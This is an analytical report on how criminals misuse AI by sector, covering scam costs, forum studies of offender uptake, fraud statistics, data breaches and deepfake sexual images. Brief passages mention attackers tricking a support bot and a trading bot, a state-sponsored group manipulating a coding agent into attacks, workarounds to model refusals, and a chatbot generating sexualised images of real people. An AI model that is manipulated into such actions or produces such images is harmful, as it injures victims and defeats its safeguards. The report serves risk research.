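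The cost, $c$, falls when offenders can reach victims through social media and when AI supplies a skill they lack, such as writing fluently in the victim's language. Offenders can then reuse the same scam in other countries by faking local figures. Atherton's list for February to April 2026 includes faked Bulgarian, Croatian and Kosovar celebrities and doctors selling creams and medicines.

Cheaper attempts also make poorer victims profitable to target. Suppose a scam costs €20 per attempt and succeeds once in a hundred tries. Ignoring the penalty, it has to take more than €2,000 from each victim to make a profit. At €2 per attempt, the threshold falls to €200. AI could therefore spread fraud to people and small firms that offenders used to ignore.

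Competition limits what criminals gain from AI. According to the commentary that Daily Baltic summarises, cybercriminals earn a return on investment of 70 to 80%. If AI halved their costs and nothing else changed, the return would rise to 240 to 260%, but more offenders would then chase the same victims, who would grow warier. Romance scammers already complain online that victims are more suspicious and that some lonely people now talk to chatbots instead.

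The victim's own use of AI matters when the offender attacks an AI system. In May 2026 a support bot at Meta reportedly let attackers take over well-known Instagram accounts, and a user reportedly tricked a trading bot into transferring $200,000 in digital tokens. Such attacks should follow the order in which sectors adopt AI more closely than other misuse does, and they could grow as firms let agents control accounts and payments.

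### Offenders as adopters

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied offenders' uptake of AI directly in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* They used a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts and messages from cybercrime communities, and picked out 97,895 threads that contained AI-related terms and began between November 2022 and December 2025. They read about 3,200 of these threads closely, and later added data up to July 2026.

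The main early misusers of AI were people who already ran automated, low-profit schemes. They filled websites with text to earn advertising money, managed networks of fake social media accounts, or ran romance scams. AI suits these schemes because it can produce the large volume of text and pictures they depend on.

Hackers took up AI more slowly than many people had feared. Beginners gained little, because most low-level cybercrime uses ready-made scripts and programming was never the main obstacle. AI mostly saved time for people who could already program. Forums advertised "Dark AI", chatbots supposedly built for crime, but the apparent developers of one admitted it was little more than an unrestricted chatbot that anyone could have set up. From January 2026, large numbers of forum members, like legitimate programmers, adopted Claude for programming. They used it mainly to write the ordinary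 software that an illegal business needs.

Hughes and colleagues compare cybercriminals to start-ups without outside investors, which have little money for experiments and share information badly. Second Thoughts' *Short Takes #2* adds that people with the skill to bring AI into crime can usually earn a living legally, and that AI changes little where offenders could already produce as much as they wanted. For example, cheaper fakes have a limited effect if the supply of misinformation already exceeds the demand.

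Crime also has something like sectors, which take up AI at different speeds. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) examined nine communities on Dread, a dark web forum, from 2018 to January 2026. They assigned each community to a stage of fraud and searched about 373,000 posts and comments for AI terms.

| Stage of fraud | Posts and comments mentioning AI | Mentions per month before ChatGPT | Mentions per month after |
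|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking skills | 1.04% | 0.2 | 19.1 |
| Stolen card data | 0.09% | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| Fraud techniques | 0.17% | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| Forged identity documents | 0.18% | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Attacks on banks | 0.05% | 0 | 0.1 |
| Money laundering | 0.04% | 0 | 0.1 |

Mentions of AI rose about 20-fold after ChatGPT's release, and 62% of them came from the hacking community. AI first came up in the community about banks 18 months after the release, and in the community about laundering after 27 months. Those dates are imprecise because the two communities mentioned AI only three and five times in all. Still, the order resembles that in the legal economy, with the people closest to software going first.

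Both studies measure what people write in public. An offender with a profitable method has reason to keep quiet, although Hughes and colleagues argue that real breakthroughs would have produced a visible trade in tools and guides. Public forums also reveal little about organised gangs and governments, which have the resources to experiment. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had manipulated its programming agent, Claude Code, into attacking large financial institutions, technology companies and government agencies with little human involvement. The forum evidence therefore covers the many small offenders much better than the few who could do the most damage.

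### Fraud with faked voices and faces

The FBI first counted AI-related complaints separately in its internet crime report for 2025. PPC Land reports 22,364 such complaints with losses of more than $893 million, out of 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in total losses. AI-related complaints accounted for about 2% of all complaints and 4% of losses.

The average complaint that mentioned AI involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the overall average. The gap is mostly due to investment scams, which take large sums with or without AI and make up about a fifth of the AI complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Outside investment scams, the average loss is about $14,500 with AI and $13,100 overall, so these figures don't show that AI makes a given type of fraud much more costly to victims.

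The FBI cautions that its AI figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims can mention AI only if they recognise it. Americans reported losing $8.65 billion to investment scams in 2025, and complaints that mention AI account for $632 million of that, or 7%. However, Mengesha and colleagues note that $7.28 billion of the total came from a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-made media. Counting all of that as AI-enabled would raise the share to 84%. The true share lies somewhere between the two.

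Most fraud also goes unreported. In the European survey, 39% of victims told the police. American surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. If that still holds, there are about 20 cases for every complaint.

British figures are smaller but rising fast. Report Fraud's *City of London Police intelligence assessment highlights emerging fraud trends* covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Reports that named AI rose from 193 in the 2024–25 financial year to 956 in 2025–26, and losses in those reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Investment fraud was again the largest group, often with faked videos of trusted public figures. Some of the rise in reports probably reflects victims' growing awareness of deepfakes, since the count depends on victims spotting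 AI.

Scams are also the largest group among the incidents added to the AI Incident Database from February to July 2026, at 49 of 257. Some exploit people's trust in a sector that did nothing wrong. In January 2026, Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, warned of faked videos in which its clinicians appeared to recommend weight-loss patches. Such a scam takes the victim's money and may also affect their treatment, whether or not the hospital itself uses AI.

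### Intrusions, and why finance has no trend

Figures for AI-assisted break-ins by victim sector are much weaker. Mengesha and colleagues asked whether such attacks on financial organisations with at least 1,000 employees were becoming more harmful, and concluded that the question was unclassifiable. To measure exposure, they needed the number of attempted attacks, but attackers don't publish their attempts and firms rarely report failed ones.

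The best substitute was Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which compiles cases from investigators, insurers and police. The figures below compare the years ending in October 2024 and October 2025.

| | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches, all sectors | 12,195 | over 22,000 |
| Breaches, finance and insurance | 927 | 1,300 |
| Of these, at firms with 1,000 or more staff | 117 | 50 |
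| Of these, at firms of unknown size | 648 | 892 |

Breaches in finance rose by 40%, while those at large financial firms fell by more than half. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall to noise, because the organisations that supply Verizon's data change from year to year and about 70% of the financial breaches have no recorded firm size. The data also do not separate AI-assisted breaches from others. The researchers assumed that nearly every sophisticated attack on finance now involves some AI, so "AI-assisted" is almost useless as a category for measuring what AI has changed.

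Finance's share of all breaches fell from 7.6% to under 6%. This is a weak sign that attackers did not concentrate on finance as they adopted AI, and the same doubts about Verizon's sample apply. Individual cases are also scattered across sectors. Atherton's lists include a theft of Mexican government data, reportedly with Claude's help, and an AI-driven ransomware operator that reportedly attacked a company's live database.

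### Sexual images and harassment

Sexual images and harassment mostly fall outside the formula, because many offenders want to humiliate somebody rather than make money. They need only a few photographs of the victim, so people they already know or follow online are most at risk. The AI Incident Database added 23 such incidents from February to July 2026, several of them among school pupils in Texas, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Tasmania. A count by sector might list the school cases under education, although the schools' own use of AI did not cause them.

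Incident counts are a poor measure of how common non-consensual sexual deepfakes are, because many victims, especially children, tell nobody. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that this abuse is now common enough that researchers should measure it with population surveys.

Hughes and colleagues consider harassment a more urgent problem than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime. In 2023, forum members were already selling fake nude images as a service, which suggests that many buyers could not easily make their own. In early 2026, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, made sexualised images of real people for ordinary users. A product decision can therefore quickly increase this kind of misuse without offenders learning new skills.

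### Restricted and open models

The Grok case suggests that access affects misuse more than the victim's sector does. Companies can control access by training a model to refuse harmful requests or limiting who may use it. Refusals have had some effect. After late 2024, forum members complained that ways around them were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some turned to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, but found them slower and less capable.

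Companies have also limited who gets their strongest models because of the risk of hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. By June it had released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Open-weight models trail restricted ones by some months, and their developers cannot recall them after release. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, about seven months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

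The delay before open models catch up could give society a warning, if offenders misuse closed models first and companies notice. Second Thoughts points out that this argument is weaker if criminals are slow to exploit new abilities. If offenders take $L$ months to exploit a new ability and open models reach it after $G$ months, the warning lasts $G - L$ months. If $G$ is seven months and $L$ is the 18 months that Dread's bank community took to mention AI at all, there would be no warning.

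Both numbers are uncertain. Kimi may still be weaker than Mythos at hacking, which would make the gap longer, and state-backed groups move much faster than forum members. But a quiet period after a restricted release is poor evidence that an open model of the same strength would be safe. Those months still give defenders time to repair software before attackers have equally strong tools. They help much less against fraud, because faking a voice or translating a message doesn't take a model with exceptional hacking ability.

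### The sectors misuse would put first

Finance ranks first for harm from AI misuse, mainly because individuals lose their savings rather than because of break-ins at banks. The information sector ranks second, because social networks carry faked adverts, sexual images and political fakes. The rest of the ranking is a judgement, because there is no common unit for comparing lost money, humiliation and a distorted election.

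| Sector | Main misuse | Place in the accident record |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Investment and payment fraud | Few recorded accidents for its AI use |
| Information | Fake adverts, images and accounts | First |
| Government and politics | Influence campaigns (41 of the 257 incidents), data theft | Wrongful arrests; serious but disputed military cases |
| Education | Sexual images of pupils | Middling |
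| Health care | Faked endorsements by doctors | Middling |

Transport and law account for many of the recorded accidents but hardly feature in the evidence on misuse. A robotaxi can injure people by accident, but it has little worth stealing. Finance has the most misuse relative to accidents of any sector. Banks can test their own models before using them, but they can't check the fake videos that scammers use to persuade customers to send money.
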